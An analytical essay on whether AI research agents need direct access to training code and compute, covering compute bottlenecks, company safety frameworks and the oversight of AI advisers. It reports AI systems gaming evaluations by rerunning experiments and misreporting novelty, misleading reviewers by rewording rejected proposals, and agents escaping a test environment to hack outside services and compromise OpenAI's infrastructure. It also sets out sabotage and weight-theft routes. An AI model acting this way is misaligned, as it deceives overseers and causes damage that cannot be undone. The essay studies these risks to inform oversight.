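In the middle row, false reports cancel out the agent's whole advantage over an adviser. In the bottom row, the agent wrongly rejects three good ideas, as the agents in the two-paper study may have done. This error is harder to catch because few people check an idea that an agent says has failed.

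Withholding access from an AI changes what people have to check, but they still have to check its work. An AI that only gives advice can't inflate the result of an experiment that a person runs, but it can present an old method as new, as both agents in InnovationEval did in their reports. An AI that can read a company's past results can cite only the most flattering ones. Code that an AI proposes can contain a shortcut that raises the score, and the person who runs it will measure the score correctly but may misunderstand what caused it. If the AI can run limited experiments itself, people also have to ask how many runs it made and which ones it left out.

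A company can automate part of this work. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method before it saw any results, so that it could not revise the description to fit them. One AI monitor compared the description with the code, another looked for forbidden data, and a separate program did the scoring. They kept one set of tests hidden from the agents. These measures take little human time, but they rely on the monitors to catch problems that people no longer look for. Anthropic expects that evaluating results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

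The most reliable way to check whether an agent was just lucky is to repeat the experiment, but larger runs cost more to repeat. A company can easily afford to repeat one of the invented project's small tests, but it would not repeat the final training run just for this check.

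## If computing power is the bottleneck, is advice enough?

A company has a limited number of chips, and when they are all busy, even an agent that can write and launch an experiment within minutes has to wait. The useful skill is then choosing which experiments to run, and an AI can do that without access to the cluster.

Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which five work, and enough chips to test 20. If it picks at random, it finds one good idea on average. With an adviser whose picks work twice as often, it finds two, the same as it would with twice as many chips. With an agent that writes code faster but picks no better, it still finds one, because the chips limit it to 20 tests. Selection matters even more if a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, as one AI researcher suggested in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). A company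 limited by chips in this way could use AI as an adviser, keep people in charge of the cluster, and lose very little.

### Labour and chips in one formula

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a set of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate has two inputs:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research, L is research labour by people or AI, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight of labour. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily labour can replace compute, whereas in the earlier formula it measured how easily one kind of work could replace another. If the elasticity is low, the scarcer input limits the pace of research, however plentiful the other is. If it is high, researchers can make up for a lack of compute, for example by designing smaller experiments.

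Take a = 0.5 and start with one unit of each input, so that Y is 1. The company gets no more chips, so K stays at 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advice multiplies research labour by 10 and access multiplies it by 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 2L/(L + 1). Advice gives 20/11, or 1.82, and access gives 200/101, or 1.98. A company that allows only advice therefore forfeits 8% of the output it could have had. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, and the loss is much larger:

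| Elasticity | Output with advice | Output with access | Share forfeited with advice | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 38% | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 54% | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 68% | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 86% | None |

The top row supports the case for advice, but it also implies that automated research is less valuable. Without more chips, AI labour could at most double the pace of research. At an elasticity of zero, neither advice nor access would add anything. So if chips limit research this tightly, there is less reason to think that AI research needs access, and also less reason to think that it is the most valuable use of AI.

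Advice that improves the experiments themselves is an exception. If an adviser makes each experiment twice as informative, the effect is the same as doubling K. At an elasticity of 0.5, output with advice then rises to 3.3, compared with 1.98 for an agent that has access but chooses experiments no better than people do. An agent with access could presumably choose as well as the adviser, though, and its output would then be 3.9. A company with only advice would produce 15% less than that.

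### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers equal one excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under such a formula, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Advice may work mainly by improving a few important decisions, which a multiplier on labour describes poorly. The formula also leaves out the better ideas an agent has after seeing its own results.

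AI labour also needs chips, so K may not stay fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on how large that share is at any company. If it is large, agents are competing with experiments for the same chips, and an adviser that answers a few questions a day would leave more chips free for experiments.

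On the other hand, an agent with access can keep chips from sitting idle. In the invented reinforcement learning project, a three-day trial sat idle for seven hours because nobody was there to restart it. If that happened in every trial, a company without overnight agents would lose about 10% of its experiment compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would then lose 16% of its output instead of 8%.

### What the companies' spending suggests

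Nobody has measured the elasticity directly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to infer it from how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their spending as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The share spent on chips should have risen if chips can easily replace researchers, and fallen if they can't. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, relying on advice in the worked example would forfeit 87% of the output.

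They then changed one assumption, to allow that useful experiments may have to grow as models do. In that case, the relevant quantity is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training run, and each of those has become more expensive relative to pay. The same data then gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this kind of formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

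Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which experiments took about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it, although the two sources may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

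The two estimates differ because of a question about machine learning that economics can't answer: how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calls the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about ever larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research might improve their methods.

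Access matters more if small experiments are informative, because a company can run thousands of them on the chips it has, and people can't launch them all and read the results. If only large experiments are informative, the company runs so few that people can easily launch them. Anthropic's automated safety researchers have had mixed results when moving their methods to larger models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest how companies could measure the elasticity. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much. In the worked example, twice the labour raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an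 elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell those apart. A hundred times the labour multiplies output by 1.98 at the lower elasticity and by 30 at the higher one, so a trial with large numbers of agents would be far more informative.

### Reasons to expect easier substitution

Without good data on AI research, forecasters have borrowed figures from other industries. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Tadepalli uses 0.61, drawing on economy-wide estimates, but his figure is for how easily one research task can replace another. His calculation leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would make advice sufficient.

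Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to think the borrowed figures are too low for AI research. Most of the figures come from studies of short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce gains little at first, because the new workers have to share the existing machines, but over time it can reorganise to make better use of the extra workers. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work within weeks. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. They cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while forecasts of automated research apply their results to changes thousands of times as large.

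Another reason is that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest runs count, and that those grow as fast as the runs do. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. The number of researchers also grew over that decade, so their work may have made up for some of the missing experiments, but such substitution would still be evidence against an elasticity near zero.

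Davidson also objects to what the borrowed figures imply. At an elasticity of 0.71, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. He considers any limit below ten implausible, because such researchers could stop bad experiments early, design better ones and optimise every part of the software. His best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, at which advice would forfeit 54% to 68% in the worked example. This reasoning depends on his sense of what superintelligent researchers could achieve, which is hard to check, and he says he could easily change his mind.

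A commenter on the post objected that the formula's result depends on where the calculation starts. The commenter's example was a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the speed of other people. With a low elasticity, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences could speed up Bob's company only about fourfold, yet real companies already work far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

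The worked example has this weakness too, because it assumes that labour and chips hold research back equally today. If chips were already ten times as plentiful relative to labour, advice would raise output 5.5 times and access would raise it 10 times, even at an elasticity of 0.5. Advice would then forfeit 45% of the output that access would give, instead of 8%. Whether advice is enough therefore depends on which input is scarcer now, as well as on how easily one replaces the other.

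### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay from 2025, approaches the problem without a formula. It compares three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power, equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
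| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | The usual mix after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp has as much computing power as NormalCorp, but only 800 people and one week. It seems obvious that they could not match NormalCorp's year of research, and the essay estimates that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match theirs. AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. If losing so much labour slows research tenfold, then gaining even more should speed it up at least tenfold, and the essay's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little therefore has to explain why adding labour would matter so much less than removing it.

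AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp. If that produced a twentyfold gain, the elasticity in the worked example would be about 0.9, and advice would forfeit about 60%. This conversion is rough because it ignores the difference in the researchers' ability.

Adding researchers may speed up progress less than losing them would slow it. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. If companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, a large increase in research staff alone could have similarly little effect. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of researchers. One commenter replied that the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, which have not multiplied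 in the same way. They also asked whether anyone could have invented reasoning models through endless tests on models the size of GPT-2, which may have been too weak to show any benefit.

SlowCorp is also hard to imagine fairly. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more, so a real company with one week could not finish one, however good its staff were. The essay asks readers to ignore such differences. But anyone who can't will blame the staff for a failure partly caused by the one-week limit, and will then expect too much from AutomatedCorp.

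### Waiting for experiments to finish

People who run these experiments mostly expect chips to be the main constraint. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a total of 900 times as much labour. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress, and one said that experiments were already queuing for chips. They still expected progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast.

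Forethought also asked about separate sources of improvement. Two of them, better experiment design and better allocation of staff and chips, are close to what an adviser could offer:

| Researcher | Speed-up of experiments from better design | Speed-up of the project from better allocation | Overall pace of progress with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 1.5 to 3 times |
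| 2 | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | About the same as from removing all bugs | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | Very little | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 10% to 15% | 5% | 3 to 10 times |

Advice could provide the whole gain if researcher 3 is right, but very little of it if researcher 5 is. The 15% and 20% that researcher 1 expected from better decisions would be a fair part of the gain if 900 times the labour speeds up progress only 1.5-fold. The sample is only five people, interviewed before research agents were in common use, but it shows that experts who agree on the bottleneck can disagree completely about how far better decisions would relieve it.

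They agreed more about small experiments. These usually take longer to code than to run, so faster coding would let a company test many more ideas with little computing power. Access would help here even if the company were short of chips for its large runs.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers which parts of their work AI would take over. All eight expected AI to automate mainly tasks such as coding and debugging over the next five years, rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. If they were right, AI would be weakest at the advice that matters most when chips are scarce. But Claude has since succeeded at suggesting next steps in cases where researchers had chosen badly, which makes the forecast look too cautious.

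Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research to improving a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before they know what to try next. Training runs also contain long chains of calculations that have to happen in order. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results.

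Better coordination tools can raise this limit, so Trammell asks how fast those tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion may take longer or not happen at all. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

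Such limits make a hundredfold increase in labour less useful, which strengthens the case for advice. But they also make every pause between steps matter more. Suppose ten 12-hour experiments must run one after another. An agent that starts each one as soon as the last finishes needs five days, while a person who starts one every morning needs almost ten. The delay need not waste computing power, because other teams can use the chips at night.

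More data may not end the dispute, because each side can explain away evidence against it. At the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants expected AI to break through each bottleneck as research sped up. Others thought that AI could automate more of the work and still get too little out of each unit of computing power to keep progress compounding. Some expected the tasks that AI can't do to limit the pace of research, and some expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that only they could do. A shortage of chips could therefore be read as a lasting barrier or as the next problem for AI to solve.

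### Who decides what runs

If the sceptics are right that chips are the scarce input, the most valuable decision in the company is which experiments get them. Suppose an AI adviser with no access to the cluster recommends 20 of the team's 100 ideas. If the research lead approves all 20 every time, the adviser in effect allocates the whole computing budget. Google DeepMind's agents reportedly control a share of its computing budget outright. A company that always follows its adviser may end up running the same experiments as one that gives its agents this control.

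When computing power is scarce, overruling good advice can also mean testing fewer good ideas. In the example of the 100 ideas, the adviser's 20 picks contain two good ideas on average. If people replace five of those picks with random choices of their own, the average falls to 1.75, a loss of 12.5%. Managers under pressure from rivals will want to avoid that loss. The loss shrinks or disappears if people can tell which of the AI's picks are weakest. In Anthropic's test, researchers' good decisions were usually better than Claude's suggestions, so people could still improve on the AI's advice in early 2026.

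Advising remains different from allocating as long as people turn down a meaningful share of proposals for reasons of their own. A high rejection rate is not enough if the rejections are random. If people reject a quarter of all proposals at random, a harmful one passes 75% of the time, and an AI that can submit it three times in different words gets it approved 98% of the time. A reviewer who understands the experiments might reject only one proposal in a hundred and still stop the harmful one, but from outside, that reviewer is hard to distinguish from one who approves almost everything unread. A company could tell them apart by adding deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches.

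Reviewers also need to see what the AI left out. If it presents only its top 20 ideas out of 100, it has already ruled out 80 before anyone else sees them. A research lead can disagree with the AI's choices for good reasons if they can read the full list and get earlier results from someone other than the AI.

Such a review is most practical when large experiments are the bottleneck. A day of a researcher's time adds little to the cost of a run that occupies 8,000 chips for a month, and a company starts few runs of that size. Review is least practical for thousands of small experiments, where access also speeds up an agent the most. A company could therefore review every large run and give agents a capped budget for small ones, although enough small jobs can add up to a large run.

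Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI versus mainly by people, and how often people review or intervene in the AI's work. If AI designs most of a company's experiments and people almost never intervene, the company has handed over much of the decision about what to run, even if a person still starts each one. But that person can stop following the AI's advice at any time. A proposal that nobody has time to read does not run, whereas if an agent controls the budget, the experiment runs unless somebody notices it and steps in.

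## What can an AI with access to training code do that an adviser cannot?

An adviser's text affects a company's models only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent with access to training code can change the next model directly. The argument's third premise, that this access is critical authority, depends on whether misusing it could do harm that people could not undo.

Most agents that can change things can't change future AI models. Suppose an agent running a retailer's sales database overwrites thousands of orders and emails customers the wrong prices. The retailer loses money and perhaps some customers, but it can restore the database from last night's backup, and the mistake doesn't affect the AI model the retailer will use next year.

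Training code shapes what later models aim at. A small change to a reward function can make a model more honest or more inclined to flatter its users. Engineers can read the changed line, but they have to infer the model's aims from its behavior in tests, because they can't read those aims from the billions of parameters that training produces.

The systems that run training code often also hold the model's safety tests and its weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of it. An agent with broad permissions on these systems may be able to affect the current model, the next one, and the evidence that either is safe.

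Faults can also pass from one model to another before anyone notices, because models now help to write training data and review code for their successors. Anthropic warns that misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that a model's developers did not intend, is rare today but could compound in this way until people lose control. Whether it compounds depends on whether people find faults faster than models pass them on. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and each generation doubles that rate, its tenth successor misbehaves in about one task out of ten. If better testing halves the rate each time instead, it falls to about one in ten million.

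### Three routes to harm

An agent with good goals can still do serious damage, because a single mistake in shared training code affects every team that uses it. If the agent in the hypothetical reinforcement learning project had merged its first version without running a small test, every model trained with that code could have been weak on hard problems.

The volume of AI-written code makes such errors more likely. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. If both have the same number of defects per line, eight times as much code contains eight times as many defects. An automated reviewer that catches a third of them leaves 5.3 times as many as before. This rough figure would be higher if engineers caught a smaller share of defects because they had eight times as much code to read. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan,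 Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also points out that people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

An AI can also competently pursue the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the reward function measures, which is rarely exactly what the developers want. A model that has learned to raise scores may keep doing so when its job is to improve another model, as the agents in InnovationEval did when they repeated runs to get lucky results. This matters more if the score comes from a safety test, because the company may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

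Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean actions by an AI that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explained how the company looked for the critical first step in each path to catastrophe. These steps, which are usually not catastrophic in themselves, included an AI tampering with the results of safety research, stealing its own weights, and sabotaging government decisions. The first two are much easier for an AI that already works inside an AI company's research systems.

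An agent that can launch jobs can also steal or misuse computing power by running work that nobody approved. By itself this mostly costs money, since people can stop the job and get the chips back. The harm becomes permanent if the agent copies a model's weights outside the company, because the company can't recall the copy. An outsider who takes over an agent also gains its permissions. In July, some of OpenAI's agents misused their access and compromised the company's research infrastructure.

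Sabotage by AI systems may be a greater danger than theft. Anthropic's concern about automated AI research was that these systems could sabotage the company's work from within. When it revised its safety policy in May 2025, it noted that this concern generally did not depend on stolen weights.

### What people can undo

Software companies log every change to shared code, and an engineer can reverse a bad one in minutes. Reversing it removes the fault from future training runs but not from models that the company has already trained.

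An agent with access to training code might change a reward function so that it slightly favours answers that sound confident. The company might then train a model with that code and use the model to write training data for a second, which helps to train a third. If somebody finds the fault only in the third model, reversing the change would be easy, but the company would also have to find out which data and models the fault affected, then repair or retrain them. If each large run takes a month, retraining all three models would take three months. A company racing its competitors might prefer to patch only the latest model and hope that this is enough.

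Logs help only if they are complete and somebody examines them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, includes a plan to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The policy still lists this "eyes on everything" state as a goal, which suggests that even a company worried about this risk does not yet have full records.

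A person normally has to approve a large training run, and people monitor it over the weeks it takes, so the company has time to stop a run that is going wrong. But the usual signs of trouble are crashes, idle chips and a model that has stopped improving. A model that is learning the wrong goal may show none of these signs, and its scores may even rise faster. Testing saved checkpoints during the run would help more than watching the chips, as long as the agent being checked has no control over the tests.

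Thousands of copies of one model may share the same flaw, whereas human engineers are different people, and one may refuse to go along with another's bad idea. The fact that companies have trusted engineers with the same permissions for years is therefore only a limited reason to doubt that the access is so dangerous. Anthropic does not treat human access as harmless either, and recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict what even their most privileged employees can do, including the chief executive.

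Companies also judge their current models to be low-risk. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) argued that the company's summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

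A favourable assessment is a good reason to give a particular model more access, but it doesn't limit what the model could do with that access. The assessment also applies to one model at one time, but permissions can easily stay in place when a new model takes over the job. As AI does more of the research behind these assessments, the evidence becomes less independent. Anthropic recommends that developers with highly automated research consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

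The premise therefore holds for an agent that can change shared training code, reach the weights and influence the safety tests, unless people would reliably notice misuse in time. Anthropic's policy likewise says that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. The premise is much weaker for an agent that runs experiments in a restricted environment containing none of the three. Such an agent can waste its compute budget or report a misleading result, but the result harms the company's models only if somebody adopts it.

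### Advice that nobody reads

Advice can have the same effect as access when people follow it without checking it. If an engineer pastes an AI adviser's reward function into the training code without reading it, the next model gets the same aims as if the adviser had made the change itself. A research lead who always accepts an AI's verdict on a safety test has in effect let the AI decide whether the model is safe. The difference between advice and access therefore shrinks as people rely more on the AI.

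It doesn't shrink equally for all three routes:

| Route to harm | Agent with access to training code and the cluster | Adviser whose suggestions people adopt unread | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error at scale | Merges a faulty change that every team then uses | Suggests the same change, which people then copy into the code | The code quickly, the trained models at great cost |
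| Pursuit of a flawed goal | Changes the training or the safety results to suit the goal | Recommends training changes or conclusions that suit the goal | Much of it if they notice early, but not a release they have already made |
| Theft or misuse of computing power | Starts unapproved jobs or copies the weights | Has to persuade a person to do it | The jobs, but not a stolen copy of the model |

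An adviser on its own has almost no way to steal a model, however careless its users are. With the other two routes, its main disadvantage is that it relies on people, who work slowly. A person who copies in ten suggestions a day can pass on at most ten mistakes a day, and might notice something wrong while copying them. An agent can make hundreds of changes a day. People can also refuse each step an adviser suggests, although this helps little if they never do.

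### What AI researchers fear

Many AI researchers share the concern about automated research, although their reasons only partly support the premise about access. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them placed automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

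The researchers' most common reason for considering automated AI research dangerous, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Six warned that whoever automated research first could gain a lasting hold on power. These fears are mostly about speed, and many would also apply to an adviser that made research twice as fast without access to a cluster. The interviewers' definition also covered any AI system that could meaningfully contribute to building frontier models. The 20 out of 25 result is therefore good evidence that researchers consider automated AI research dangerous, but not that they think the danger comes from access.

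The number is also weak evidence of how common this view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. They recruited seven through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They sought out people who disagreed, but the sample was not random. They used Claude to sort the transcripts by position for the paper's charts, including the one showing how serious people thought the risk was. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. The interviews took place before most of the rise in agent use that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

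Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would miss the period when it has the most access to training code.

The participants were divided on whether governments or companies should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI system crossed them. One problem is that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research.

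### What the rules measure

A rule about automated research could apply when a model reaches a certain ability, when research speeds up by a certain amount, or when a company gives a model certain permissions. The argument about critical authority is mainly about permissions. The companies' published frameworks rely more on ability and speed:

| Company | Ability of the model | Effect on research | Permissions |
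|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Progress at least doubles, plausibly because of automation | A separate threshold covers AI with extensive access to sensitive assets |
| Google DeepMind | Could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | AI use has made progress much faster than in the past | Not a threshold, but Google can restrict them as a safeguard |
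| OpenAI | A superhuman research scientist, at the higher level | Helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, at the lower level | Not a threshold |

Anthropic comes closest to a rule about access. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, an AI system crosses a threshold only if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceive. Anthropic says the threshold will probably apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where it could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence of their safety.

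Anthropic's commitments for that point are much weaker. It recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that their AI will not commit sabotage with irreversible consequences, probably by restricting what the AI can reach and by reviewing code. But it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It plans instead to publish reports every three to six months describing its models, its monitoring and the level of risk. Those reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

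Anthropic's threshold for research speed shows how hard it is to define a red line. The company clarified the threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July, admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold requires the rate of progress to double, so that the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. If the effective scale of training normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic may be close to this line, since METR estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, METR used a different baseline, and the threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

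In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI does a great deal of the research but overall progress stays steady, for example because discoveries are getting harder to find. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement. But it means a company could give its agents control of most of its research without ever crossing the threshold for speed of progress.

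Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same gap. Google's agents reportedly control a share of its computing budget, yet the company found no significant acceleration of its research in October. A threshold based on research speed would not be reached in that case, whatever permissions the agents had. An adviser with no access could still reach it by speeding up research enough.

Google's response does cover permissions. One of its listed safeguards is "limiting affordances", which means restricting what a model can do in its environment. Once a model crosses a relevant threshold, an internal body must review the remaining risk before external release or any "high-risk" internal use, but not before Google develops the model further. The framework also has an earlier warning level for models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that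 Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels. If a model reaches a Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. This covers the period when a model might work on its own successor. But the framework does not specify those safeguards, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis published soon after it appeared. A later critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes the same criticism and also objects to OpenAI deciding for itself whether it has reached the line. In OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside organisation had evaluated.

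Even a more familiar threshold can be hard to apply. After the July compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet that level. Hacking ability matters for research access too, because an agent that can break through restrictions may have more access than it was given.

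California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, as Chan and colleagues explain. This covers a research agent long before any customer can use it. But the requirement does not limit what the agent may do, and a company could comply while giving it full access. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so a gap in the frameworks can easily become a gap in the law.

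### Keeping a list of permissions

A company could close part of this gap by writing down what its AI may do. Chan and colleagues' March 2026 paper proposes 14 measures of automated AI research, including a list of permissions. The list would show how much human review, if any, an AI needs for each important action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. Most companies must already make these decisions when they set up research agents, so the extra work would mainly be collecting them from different teams and keeping the list current.

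The list of permissions would not show whether people follow the rules. A company might grant exceptions freely, or its reviewers might approve everything they see. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest asking staff about AI's part in each high-stakes decision, such as whether to launch a large run. One proposed question is whether people adopted an AI's recommendation without significant changes. The answers would help reveal an adviser with too much influence, which the list would not show.

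Another measure would track defects in a sample of AI-written code, analyses and monitoring logs. The company would record what kind of review each piece of work received, how serious any defect was and when somebody found it. If people found most defects before the code went into use, the danger of faults passing into later models would be smaller than it looks. If they found many months later, being able to reverse a change would offer much less protection. The main weakness of this measure is that it would miss defects nobody has found yet.

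Companies may not want to publish any of this, because a detailed list of permissions could help an attacker find weaknesses. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments for some of the measures, including the survey of high-stakes decisions and a count of attempts by AI to subvert research, but they don't include permissions in their list of promising candidates. A government that followed their list could learn how often AI had influenced a major decision, but not which actions an AI could take without approval.

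## What happened when a company cut back its research agents' access?

In July 2026, OpenAI had to take permissions away from AI systems that its research already depended on. The company later published figures on how its chip use changed, and these are the best public evidence of what a company loses when it imposes such a restriction.

OpenAI discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

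### Two rounds of restrictions

OpenAI first shut down the container service it used for training. A container is a sealed-off space for running a program, and a model that practises programming during reinforcement learning needs one to run its code. OpenAI also paused any work in its research clusters that let its most capable models run code or use tools that might reach the internet.

The company restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", though it did not say how many days this took. It then decided separately for each workload whether it could resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, four weeks after the discovery.

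OpenAI began a second round of restrictions on August 7, allowing its next model, Astra, to run only in higher-security environments because it might have critical hacking abilities. Many Astra workloads then had to wait until engineers moved them there. OpenAI still released the model on September 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, but it has not said when it would have released Astra without the restrictions.

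Both rounds of cuts mainly affected models that OpenAI was training or testing. The coding agents that researchers use every day seem to have lost much less access, since in mid-August they were still doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every human workday.

### Where the computing power went

In the week after August 7, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some work to models they could still use, and some researchers told the company they had done so.

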